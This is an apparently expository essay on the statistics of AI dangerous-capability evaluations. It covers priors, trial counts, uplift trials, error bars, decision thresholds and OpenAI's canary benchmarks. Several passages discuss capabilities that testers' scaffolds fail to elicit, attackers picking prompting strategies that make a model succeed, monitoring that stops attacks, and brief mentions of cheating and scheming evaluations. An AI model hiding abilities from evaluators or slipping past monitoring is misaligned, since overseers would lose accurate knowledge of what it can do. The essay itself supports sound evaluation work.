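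An engineer who has built similar systems does have an opinion about λ, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that their flat prior is rather unrealistic. They therefore ask what an assessor would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterward that the program has a 50 percent chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already give it a 46 percent chance, which the test raises to 50 percent. If someone claims very high reliability after a short test, nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior, so a reviewer should examine the prior.

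### 275 million miles

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In the United States, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If a test fleet causes no deaths, the number of miles needed for 95 percent confidence is

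n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

The same formula gave 59 trials for a p of 0.05, but here it counts miles instead of trials. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Car makers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles.

These figures assume that nobody dies during the test. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough evidence that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock observe that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure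 as it improves.

### When a modest claim is enough

Testing works well for more modest claims. If a safety system responds correctly to 4,602 realistic demands in a row, testers can be 99 percent confident that its probability of malfunction per demand is below 1 in 1,000, provided they would have noticed any malfunction.

Bishop and colleagues describe the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software that would shut it down in an emergency was originally meant to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second means of protection. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and an extensive analysis of the code. Statistical testing supported it only after they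 had licensed the reactor.

When software must be far more reliable than testing can show, authorities judge it on other grounds. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini discuss guidance for aircraft software that sets no numerical limit for software errors because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. The guidance describes good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini think falls far short of the assurance needed.

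### The most pessimistic prior

When so much depends on the prior, assessors need one they can defend. They can rarely say how likely each possible value of p is, but they may be able to justify a single statement, such as "I am 90 percent sure that p is below 0.01". Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the result from the one least favourable to the claim being assessed. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, say that this avoids conclusions that come from assumptions made for mathematical convenience.

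Take an AI model that testers think is probably incapable of a task. They are 90 percent sure that p is at most 0.01, and they want to claim that it is at most 0.05. Which prior makes a run of failures least convincing? It puts the whole 90 percent at exactly 0.01, because among the values in that range, 0.01 makes failures least likely. It puts the other 10 percent just above 0.05, where the claim is false but failures are still as likely as possible. After n failures, the confidence that p is at most 0.05 is therefore at least

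0.9 × 0.99^n / (0.9 × 0.99^n + 0.1 × 0.95^n)

The testers might also want to know the chance that the next trial succeeds, which has a different worst prior. Before any trial, that prior puts the 10 percent at p = 1, a model that always succeeds, so the chance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 10.9 percent. After each failure, the worst prior puts the 10 percent at a lower value of p, which a computer can find.

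| Failures in a row | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence that p is at most 0.05 | 90% | 90.4% | 91% | 93% | 99% |
| Highest chance that the next trial succeeds | 10.9% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

One failure cuts the worst-case chance of a success on the next trial to a third, because it rules out a model that always succeeds. The failure hardly affects the claim about 0.05, since a model with a p of 0.06 would also nearly always fail a single trial. Strigini (2023) explains that even if a system belongs to the unlucky 10 percent, a long record of safe operation shows that it cannot be very bad.

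With this partial prior, 19 failures are enough for 95 percent confidence that p is at most 0.05, compared with 59 when the testers use the count alone. However, the method assumes the worst only about what the testers leave unspecified and does not check their 90 percent figure. If they had been 70 percent sure, they would have needed 51 failures. Bishop and colleagues also found that the method can be very pessimistic when there is little test evidence. They consider an engineer who is 99 percent sure that the probability of a malfunction is below 1 in 100,000 and who, to be safe, claims only 1 in 1,000. If the remaining 1 percent stands for a program that always malfunctions, the overall probability of a malfunction is just over 1 in 100, about ten times what the engineer claimed.

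Nobody really holds a prior in which p is either exactly 0.01 or just above 0.05. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls such priors degenerate and shows that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior. The basic method also assumes that trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) aim to relax this assumption.

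For AI models, the more serious difficulty is the assumption that p is the same in the test as in use. If the testers' 10 percent doubt is entirely about an ability that their scaffold fails to draw out, more failures cannot reduce it, because a model with such a hidden ability always fails the test. A model with a p of 0.01 would sometimes succeed, so after 59 failures the lowest confidence that p is at most 0.05 in real use falls from 90 percent to 83 percent. The testers should therefore say how much of their doubt is about elicitation before they use the formula.

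Prior assessments can also be badly wrong despite a lot of careful work. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

### Proven in use

A manufacturer that cannot test a new version for a million years may instead cite the old version's long, satisfactory record. Engineers call this argument "proven in use". According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508 allows it only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They find this too strict. A small change rarely makes a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, but it is hard to say how relevant.

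Salako and colleagues propose that assessors state a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. It could be worse because a correction introduced a new bug, or because a better development process happened to produce an unusually poor program. If testing has made the assessors 95 percent confident that the old version meets a limit, and they are 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85 percent confident that the new one meets it too (100 − 5 − 10). Certainty that the old version meets the limit would raise this only to 90 percent. Salako and colleagues use full conservative priors instead of this simple bound, and find that seemingly similar statements of "no worse" can support quite different claims.

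Littlewood and Strigini are more doubtful about arguments from similar products, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Even if the products were comparable, a short record of success would be weak evidence. If a company's last n products all met their requirements, and the assessor had no earlier opinion, the chance that the next product will meet its requirement is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five products that chance is 86 percent, which is little assurance for an aircraft.

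They prefer small, well-understood changes, with each version kept in service long enough to build up its own record. But in some large systems, after a long history of corrections, the next correction was as likely to make the program less reliable as more reliable.

### Rare successes and deliberate attackers

The arithmetic of rare events is the same for AI models. To be 95 percent confident that a million attempts have less than a 5 percent chance of producing any success, testers need about 58 million failed attempts with no successes. At the speed and price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest cyber range, that test would take 100,000 years of running time and cost about $10 billion. Running copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. Showing with the same confidence that the chance of success per attempt is below 5 percent takes only 59 such runs, all failures,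 so it is feasible to test a model for an ability that it would show often, as it was to test the modest claim at Sizewell B.

That case also suggests how a developer could manage with fewer test attempts. Suppose the developer wants an attacker's chance of success to be below 0.005 per attempt. Showing this by testing the model alone takes 598 failures in a row. If monitoring would stop nine attacks in ten, whether or not the model could complete them, a p below 0.05 would be enough, and 59 failures in a row would show it. But if the attackers who get the most out of the model are also the best at avoiding the monitoring, the developer needs a lower p.

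Knight and Leveson's result is also a reason to expect that two teams with separate scaffolds will tend to miss the same capabilities. Some capabilities are probably harder to elicit than others, just as some inputs are harder to program for.

A bigger difference from conventional software testing is that AI models face deliberate attackers. Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs to be statistically representative of real use, and they know of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Inputs from weather and air traffic are not chosen to expose bugs, but an attacker who finds a bug that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years may be able to trigger it every time.

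Salako and colleagues write the overall probability of malfunction as the sum of t_i × q_i, where t_i is the share of demands that are of type i and q_i is the probability of malfunction on that type. In a stress test, engineers raise the shares of the types known to cause trouble, so that the system does worse in the test than it will in use. An attacker can go further and send only the worst type. Suppose 1 percent of prompting strategies let a model succeed half the time and the rest never work. If testers pick a strategy at random for each trial, p is 0.005, and there is about a 74 percent chance that all 59 trials fail. For an attacker who knows one of the working strategies, p is 0.5.

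The even-chance result is therefore only a best case. After testers fail a thousand times, an attacker who searches for weaknesses more skilfully may have much more than an even chance of succeeding within the next thousand attempts. A harsher test is still useful, but only if the testers find the strategies that matter, and more random trials would find them very slowly. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that their bound for tasks with milestones covers even attackers who adapt and remember, provided the transport assumption holds.

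### Each model breaks the record of the last

The "proven in use" argument is weakest for AI capabilities. Software manufacturers try to make each version malfunction less often, so it is reasonable to expect a new version to be no worse than the last. AI developers, however, try to make each model more capable, which usually makes it better at dangerous tasks too. Safety training may make a new model refuse more often, but it doesn't remove the ability. The probability that the new model's p is no higher than the old one's may therefore be small, in which case the old model's failures provide almost no assurance about the new one.

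The formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) fails for the same reason. It assumes that every product has the same chance of meeting its requirement, but each new model may be closer to the threshold than the last. Every model before Mythos Preview had failed to complete the attack on The Last Ones, so an assessor relying on that record would have been most confident of another failure just before Mythos Preview succeeded.

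A trend in partial results is a better guide than a count of earlier failures. If successive models complete 10, 16 and 22 of 32 steps, the next may well complete all 32, although none has yet. But predicting from a trend is extrapolation, as with the bug-removal curve, and testers cannot check the trend beyond the results they have.

Testers can more safely infer a weaker model's failure from a stronger model's than the reverse. If a strong model fails a task, a weaker one from the same developer will probably fail it too. Suppose that 59 failures have made testers 95 percent confident that the strong model's p is below 0.05, and that they are 95 percent sure the weaker model is no better at this task. They can then be at least 90 percent confident that the weaker model's p is also below 0.05, without testing it. Similarly, if a model succeeds at a task, a newer and more capable one can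 probably do it too. Neither inference is certain. A small model with special training may outperform a larger one at a particular task, and the strong model may have failed because it refused or because the scaffold did not suit it.

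## What do evaluators now report about their uncertainty?

Anyone who judges a model's ability from a run of failures, a trend or a stronger model's record relies on the testers to publish how many trials they ran, what they counted as success and what they assumed. Most reporting practices come from benchmarks with hundreds of short questions, and even for those, testers have often published scores without an uncertainty range.

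### A complaint about missing error bars

In October 2024, Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly criticised OpenAI for reporting safety test results as single figures. They repeated the criticism in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025). They argued that both a generative model's outputs and the risks companies test for are uncertain. They found leaving out this uncertainty most alarming in tests for extreme and improbable outcomes, such as an AI gaining autonomy.

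They put the question to Andrew Gelman, a statistician who had taught one of them. Gelman replied on his blog that he knew too little about the field to explain the omission. He recommended repeating the work from different starting points, but warned that the resulting spread is roughly a lower limit on the uncertainty. His example was fitting a line by least squares. The calculation gives the same line from any starting point, so repeating it shows no variation, although a different sample of data would give a different line. Rerunning an agent in a scaffold that hides its abilities is misleading in the same way. Gelman said that learning more requires modeling how the data came about.

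Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, answered in the comments that the company does measure error bars internally. He blamed their absence from publications on "bad historical convention and laziness" and on writing for a worldwide audience. He also pointed out that the sample size is unclear when, for example, a test has 3 topics and 150 questions and one trained model answers each question 10 times.

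Suppose the model scores 80 percent. If all 1,500 answers are independent, the 95 percent margin is about 2 percentage points either way. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the ten repeats add no information, and the margin for 150 questions is about 6 points. The test covers only three topics, which is a small sample for a claim about science in general. It also covers only one model, so the data contain no information about how much models trained with this method vary.

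Anthropic published a paper on adding error bars soon after the first complaint. It recommended repeated sampling, robust standard errors and enough questions to detect the differences of interest. But in March 2025, Strauss and O'Reilly found that system cards, which developers publish about new models, still generally lacked intervals or measures of robustness. NIST has since also observed that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars and other basic expressions of uncertainty.

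Sanders's difficulty is a good reason to explain an error bar, but evaluators should still report the counts behind it. From "3 topics, 150 questions, 10 answers each", a reader can work out any of the margins above. The count for a one-off test is even shorter, such as "0 of 1", and readers can understand it without statistical training.

### Guidance for tests with many questions

In January 2026, NIST published an initial public draft of its detailed advice, AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March, and an international group of AI institutes was still citing the draft in July. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, including how to choose and run one and how to analyse and report the results. NIST acknowledges that such benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

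A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST's summary of it, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the questions in the test might be unusually easy or hard.

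The agent from the earlier example succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of tasks and 0.8 on the rest. If testers run it ten times on each of 100 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error on its average success rate is about 2.5 percentage points for those 100 tasks, but 5.7 for tasks of that kind in general. NIST warns that two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of tasks.

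NIST tested its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent when they repeated a table question than when they repeated a fallacy question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Rerunning a single table question would therefore tell testers relatively little about how models do on the others. A tester who can run only one more trial would want to know which kind of task they have, but they can't learn this from a single score.

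NIST also found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. NIST suggests that different questions are difficult for people and models, or that the writers' labels are inaccurate even for people. This weakens the case for interpreting one failed trial by asking experts how hard the task was. The relation may be closer for long practical tasks than for these short exam questions, but testers should not assume so.

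Canada's institute gives the plainest advice on intervals. In the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, it proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, which gives a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89 percent, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. The institute describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from another set of similar questions, which slightly overstates what the interval covers. The score on the second set would also vary by chance, so it would fall within the interval only about five times in six.

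For 100 questions, it hardly matters which formula the testers use. For one trial it matters enormously:

| Method for a 95% interval | 83 of 100 correct | One trial, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) | 76–90% | 0–0% |
| Wilson interval | 74–89% | 0–79% |
| Exact interval | 74–90% | 0–97.5% |

The first method is the one most people learn, and for a single failure it implies that success is impossible. A tester who follows the Canadian advice after one trial should therefore name the method. The exact interval is the safest choice because its stated error rate holds for any number of trials. (Its upper end is 97.5 percent, and not 95, because this interval is two-sided.)

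The institute also asks evaluators to explain to what extent people checked any automatic scoring and to disclose their relationship with the developer. It accepts that some material is too dangerous to publish, and suggests sharing more with governments and developers than with the public. Secrecy rarely justifies withholding the number of trials, however, because that number, unlike a working prompt, is of almost no use to an attacker.

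### The tests that the guidance leaves out

In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union issued the *Best Practice* document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They ask evaluators to run several trials per question, use power analysis (a calculation of how many questions are needed to detect a difference of a given size), and report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals.

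All of this is sensible for the automated tests it covers, but the network explicitly excludes agentic evaluations, human uplift studies (which measure how much better people do with a model's help), open-world evaluations and the interpretation of results. The excluded tests are the hardest to repeat, and when there are only one or two results, most of the evaluator's work is interpreting them. The network does say that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers elsewhere for the rest, including to Kapoor and colleagues' work on open-world tests.

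Some of the network's advice cannot be applied directly to tests with few tasks. The network advises evaluators to divide their questions into separate sets, with roughly 70 to 80 percent for refining prompts and settings and 20 to 30 percent for the reported result. It calls breaking this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. A test with ten long tasks would have only two or three left for the reported result, and a test with one task cannot be divided this way.

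The rule against tuning on test questions is meant to keep testers from overstating what a model can do on new ones. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the greater worry is usually understating it. An attacker who wants to break into one particular network can refine prompts against that network for as long as it takes. It is therefore reasonable for testers with a single task to tune on it, as long as they disclose this and count every attempt, including those they considered practice. A success on the thirtieth attempt proves that the model can do the task, but reporting it as "1 of 1" would be badly misleading about p, the probability of success per attempt.

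Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model rather than a fault in the test. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. Evaluators can argue for both kinds of validity after one trial, mostly by Type B reasoning.

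Reproducibility is harder. On a strict reading, someone must actually reproduce the result, so a test that can only happen once would never qualify. A more workable reading requires that another team be able to follow the same procedure and rescore the same logs. That would not measure the chance variation between runs, so a developer who claims reproducibility in this sense should say that nobody has repeated the trial. The Canadian institute avoids the problem by asking for enough detail to permit replication "where feasible".

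Guidance for uplift studies is starting to appear. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of such studies. The solutions practitioners are developing include standard task libraries and versioned test infrastructure, so that a later team can at least use the same set-up. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, add a fifth principle, covering transparency, repeatability and verification, to an established framework of four kinds of validity.

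On 24 November 2026, NIST released a first draft of its own, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that an executive order tells US agencies to use in place of artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

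Uplift studies need this guidance because even a large one can leave the main question open. The clearest example is the wet-lab study mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published in February 2026.

Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble viral reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. The primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen beforehand, was completing the whole workflow.

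In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. Nine completions are far too few to show that AI gave no uplift.

The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with an approximate 95 percent interval of 0.22 to 2.8. The data are therefore compatible with models making novices much less likely to finish or nearly tripling their chances. If the models had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have failed to find a significant difference about seven times in ten. The researchers would have needed roughly 640 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

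The individual tasks provide more information, because many more people succeeded at them. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 6 percent of the time. But across five independent tasks, chance would produce at least one gap that unlikely about a quarter of the time, so the cell-culture result is weak evidence on its own.

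Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85 percent chance that the models helped at all and about a 13 percent chance that they at least doubled the chance of success. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. The estimate is also for a single typical task, not the whole workflow. Another of their analyses suggested that participants with models got further through the intermediate steps.

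Mid-2025 models probably helped a little. A large effect is unlikely but not excluded, and the main yes/no outcome was too rare to settle the matter. The trial cannot rule out a doubling, but it offers reassurance that the models would not let most novices finish the work, at least for the models and participants tested.

The trial also shows that some novices could already do the task without AI, since five people completed the workflow with only the internet.

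The trial had 153 participants, which makes a Type A evaluation of the variation between novices possible. But it was run only once, in one period and with one generation of models, so estimating how the result would change with better models or more practice at using them requires judgement. A second trial would need new novices and would presumably use newer models, so it would measure a different quantity.

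### What reports in 2026 contain

Reports from 2026 contain most of the information readers would want, but seldom in one place. AISI's posts on its cyber ranges gave the token budget and the number of successes and attempts, which is enough to calculate exact confidence intervals. Readers have to judge for themselves how much more an attacker might achieve with better tools.

METR gave intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol and, unusually, showed the effect of different rules for scoring cheating. But it stated its overall conclusion only in words. The external reviewers of DeepMind's argument about scheming also gave their grades in words, without numbers.

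Benchmarks still produce the most precise figures. Scale AI, working with NIST's centre for AI testing, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 models scored about 67 percent. With 600 questions, the sampling interval for such a score is roughly 63 to 71 percent. (The true figure for a top scorer is likely to be a little lower, because the best of 30 scores usually owes something to luck.)

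Scale's research lead says part of the purpose is to learn how much a model could help a novice. A score of 67 percent, give or take 4 points, measures answers to written questions and does not show whether a novice could use those answers in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues measured something much closer to the harm, and their interval ran from 0.22 to 2.8. A reader who compared only the widths of the intervals would trust the wrong test. A report therefore needs to state what was measured as well as how wide the interval is.

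### A wording for a single trial

Testers can report a one-off result in a few sentences if they state the count, the bound and the judgements separately. Readers who disagree with a judgement can then replace it and keep the rest. In this example, an agent has made one attempt to take over a simulated company network and failed. All the figures are invented, and the judged ones come from the earlier worked example.

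> The model failed its one attempt at the full task, stopping at step 14 of 32. The testers had decided beforehand that success meant reaching the protected database within 100 million tokens, without human help. They made no practice attempts at this task and discarded no runs. The result alone puts the probability of success under these conditions below 0.95, at 95 percent confidence (exact one-sided bound), which rules out only a model that nearly always succeeds. The remaining figures rest on judgement. Before the trial, the testers gave a 40 percent chance (range 20–60) that the model is capable of the task, meaning that with good elicitation it would succeed in half of its attempts. They gave a 30 percent chance (range 10–50) that their prompts and tools would miss the capability entirely if the model had it. They based both figures on tests of four earlier models, which they consider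 weak evidence. Combining these judgements with the failed attempt gives a 30 percent chance (range 12–53) that the model is capable. This assumes that an incapable model never succeeds and that the scoring was correct. It does not use the step at which the model stopped and does not cover networks with active defenders.

The 30 percent figure is the worked example's result for one failure. The low end of the range comes from using the two lowest judgements, and the high end from using the two highest. A reader who thinks the testers' tools were excellent can put in 5 percent for missed elicitation and get 26 percent. Whether any of these figures is low enough to release the model is a separate decision.

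If the agent had succeeded, the count would be 1 of 1 and the lower bound on p would be 0.05. The testers would then mainly have to judge whether the success was genuine. They might write: "Two people read the full log and estimated a 3 percent chance that the agent found the solution online or that the scoring was wrong."

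## When should an uncertain result count as crossing a threshold?

Evaluators may estimate a 30 percent chance that a model is capable of an attack, but the developer still has to decide whether to apply the stronger safeguards. Inspectors face the same problem when a measurement falls close to a legal limit. In 2012, JCGM, the committee behind the GUM, published a guide called *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*. It recommends fixing and stating beforehand a decision rule for how uncertainty affects whether inspectors accept or reject an item.

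### Moving the line

One of the guide's examples is a limit of 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of industrial waste water. Suppose a laboratory measures 9.9, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5. The simplest rule, which accepts any sample that measures 10 or less, would pass this one, even though it has a 42 percent chance of being over the limit if the errors follow a normal distribution.

The laboratory could instead accept only samples that measure 9.0 or less, which is at least two standard uncertainties below the limit of 10. JCGM calls this guarded acceptance, and the gap between 9.0 and 10 is a guard band. An accepted sample then has at most a 2.3 percent chance of being over the limit. But the laboratory also rejects many good samples. It would reject a sample that measures 9.5, even though that sample has an 84 percent chance of being within the limit.

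A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. In another example, the police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 percent to enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h. If they want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, they should ticket only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more.

JCGM calls the risk of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the corresponding mistakes are a miss, when testers clear a model that is above the threshold, and a false alarm, when they treat a model below the threshold as above it. Moving the pass/fail line makes one mistake rarer and the other more common, so testers need better evidence to make both rarer.

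Testers who count successes can build a guard band by allowing fewer of them. Suppose the threshold is a success probability of 0.2. This table shows how often four rules would clear a model exactly at the threshold, and how often they would raise a false alarm about a model with a p of 0.05:

| Clear the model if it has | Clears a model with p = 0.2 | False alarm for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1 success in 10 trials | 38% | 9% |
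| no success in 10 trials | 11% | 40% |
| no success in 14 trials | 4% | 51% |
| no success in 1 trial | 80% | 5% |

With a single trial, even the strictest rule clears a model that fails the task, and a model at the threshold fails four times out of five. Testers therefore need another way to add a safety margin. They can set an easier task and treat success at it as a warning, or they can act on a fairly low probability that the model has the dangerous capability.

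### What each mistake costs

JCGM treats how low that probability should be as a business or policy decision, but observes that, with a suitable economic model, the cheapest rule can be calculated directly. For a yes/no decision, the calculation is short.

Let q be the probability that the model is above the threshold, given all the evidence and judgement available. Let C₁ be the cost of a false alarm and C₂ the cost of a miss. If the developer treats the threshold as crossed, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)C₁. If it clears the model, the expected cost is qC₂. Treating the threshold as crossed is cheaper when qC₂ is greater than (1 − q)C₁, which is the same as

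q > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off probability is 50 percent. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5 percent, and at 100 times it is about 1 percent. The formula can also show how much worse a given cut-off treats one error than the other. A laboratory that accepts at most a 2.3 percent chance of a bad sample is acting as if a miss were about 42 times as bad as a false alarm. Police who insist on 99.9 percent certainty are acting as if one wrong ticket were as bad as letting 999 speeding drivers go.

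C₂ should be based on the expected harm that safeguards would prevent, rather than the full harm of a catastrophe. A miss does not usually lead to a catastrophe, since someone would also have to misuse the model and succeed, and safeguards help only if they could have stopped that person. Suppose the safeguards cost S whether or not the model needs them, and would prevent an expected harm of H if the model is capable. They are worth applying when q is greater than S/H, which is the same rule with C₁ = S and C₂ = H − S. If S is $50 million and H is $1 billion (both invented figures), the cut-off is 5 percent. Safeguards that attackers can easily get around have a small H, so they are worth their cost only at a higher q.

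In the earlier worked example, there was still a 21 percent chance that the model was capable after three failures. With a cut-off of 5 percent, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed, even though the model has never succeeded. Clearing the model would lead to less expected harm only if a miss were less than about four times as harmful as a false alarm. The experts' judgements in that example gave chances from just over 5 percent to 46 percent, all above the cut-off, so they would not need to settle their disagreement before this decision.

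More reruns could not bring the probability below 17 percent, and a second independent team brought it down only to 9 percent. If a third team with its own scaffold also saw three failures, and its mistakes were independent of the others', the probability would fall to 3.7 percent and the developer could clear the model. Under the cost rule, then, a further test is useful to this decision only if some possible result would move the probability across the cut-off.

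A developer also has more than two options. Each safeguard has its own cost and benefit, and so its own cut-off. If monitoring costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, it is worthwhile when q is above 1 percent. If delaying the release costs $100 million and would prevent a further $500 million of harm, it is worthwhile only when q is above 20 percent. If q is 10 percent, the developer should monitor the model but not delay its release.

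### OpenAI's canaries

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High level and a Critical level for several kinds of risk. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first model that OpenAI treated as High as a precaution, for biological risk. OpenAI gave later models the same label. In the system card for GPT-5-Codex, for instance, it wrote that it was "treating" the model as High in biology and chemistry, like GPT-5, but that the model's cyber abilities fell short of High. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also fell short of High in cyber abilities, and predicted that a model would cross that threshold soon.

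OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI could not test this directly because its simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an attack. Instead, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes "canary thresholds" on three benchmarks: professional-level hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications, and simulated networks. OpenAI considers doing well on all three necessary for High capability but not sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet every threshold. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability but could not rule it out, and treated the model as High.

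This design is sensible if missing a capable model would do serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20 percent chance of High capability before testing, and that a capable model would meet all three canary thresholds 95 percent of the time and an incapable one 30 percent of the time. A model that meets all three then has a 44 percent chance of being capable, and one that falls short has a less than 2 percent chance. If the developer clears models only when this chance is below 5 percent, it should clear the model that falls short and not the one that meets all three, which is how the canaries would sort them. But if capable models fell short 20 percent of the time, a model that fell short would still have a 7 percent chance of being capable, and the developer should not clear it. The method therefore depends on capable models almost never falling short, and OpenAI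 is making that judgement when it claims that the benchmarks are necessary.

OpenAI ran each hacking puzzle 16 times to estimate the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, which suits an attacker who can keep trying. For the web flaws, it ran 34 challenges three times each and reported the average success rate per attempt, because an attacker who wants to avoid notice needs consistency. On this benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87 percent. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If both models made the same 102 attempts, the gap is about three successes, which chance could easily produce. So if the benchmark's threshold lay between the two scores, chance could have determined which side each model fell on.

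OpenAI also builds in a margin by counting a refusal to answer as a success at the dangerous task when it decides whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. A model that refuses may still be able to do the task, so counting the refusal as a failure could make a capable model look safe.

The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dropped the distinction between treating a model as High and finding that it is High. He called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

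### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

The Critical level in cybersecurity is far more demanding. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, then unreleased. It cited a few days of preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, but gave no counts or probability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions in all its agentic uses, including training.

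JCGM describes a similar two-stage procedure for nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to fatten animals. A high reading makes a sample suspect, and a second test has to confirm the result. The laboratory in the example sets its threshold above the legal limit, so that a suspect sample has at least a 95 percent chance of exceeding that limit. OpenAI instead acted before it was confident, which makes sense when the measures are temporary and missing a real danger would have serious consequences.

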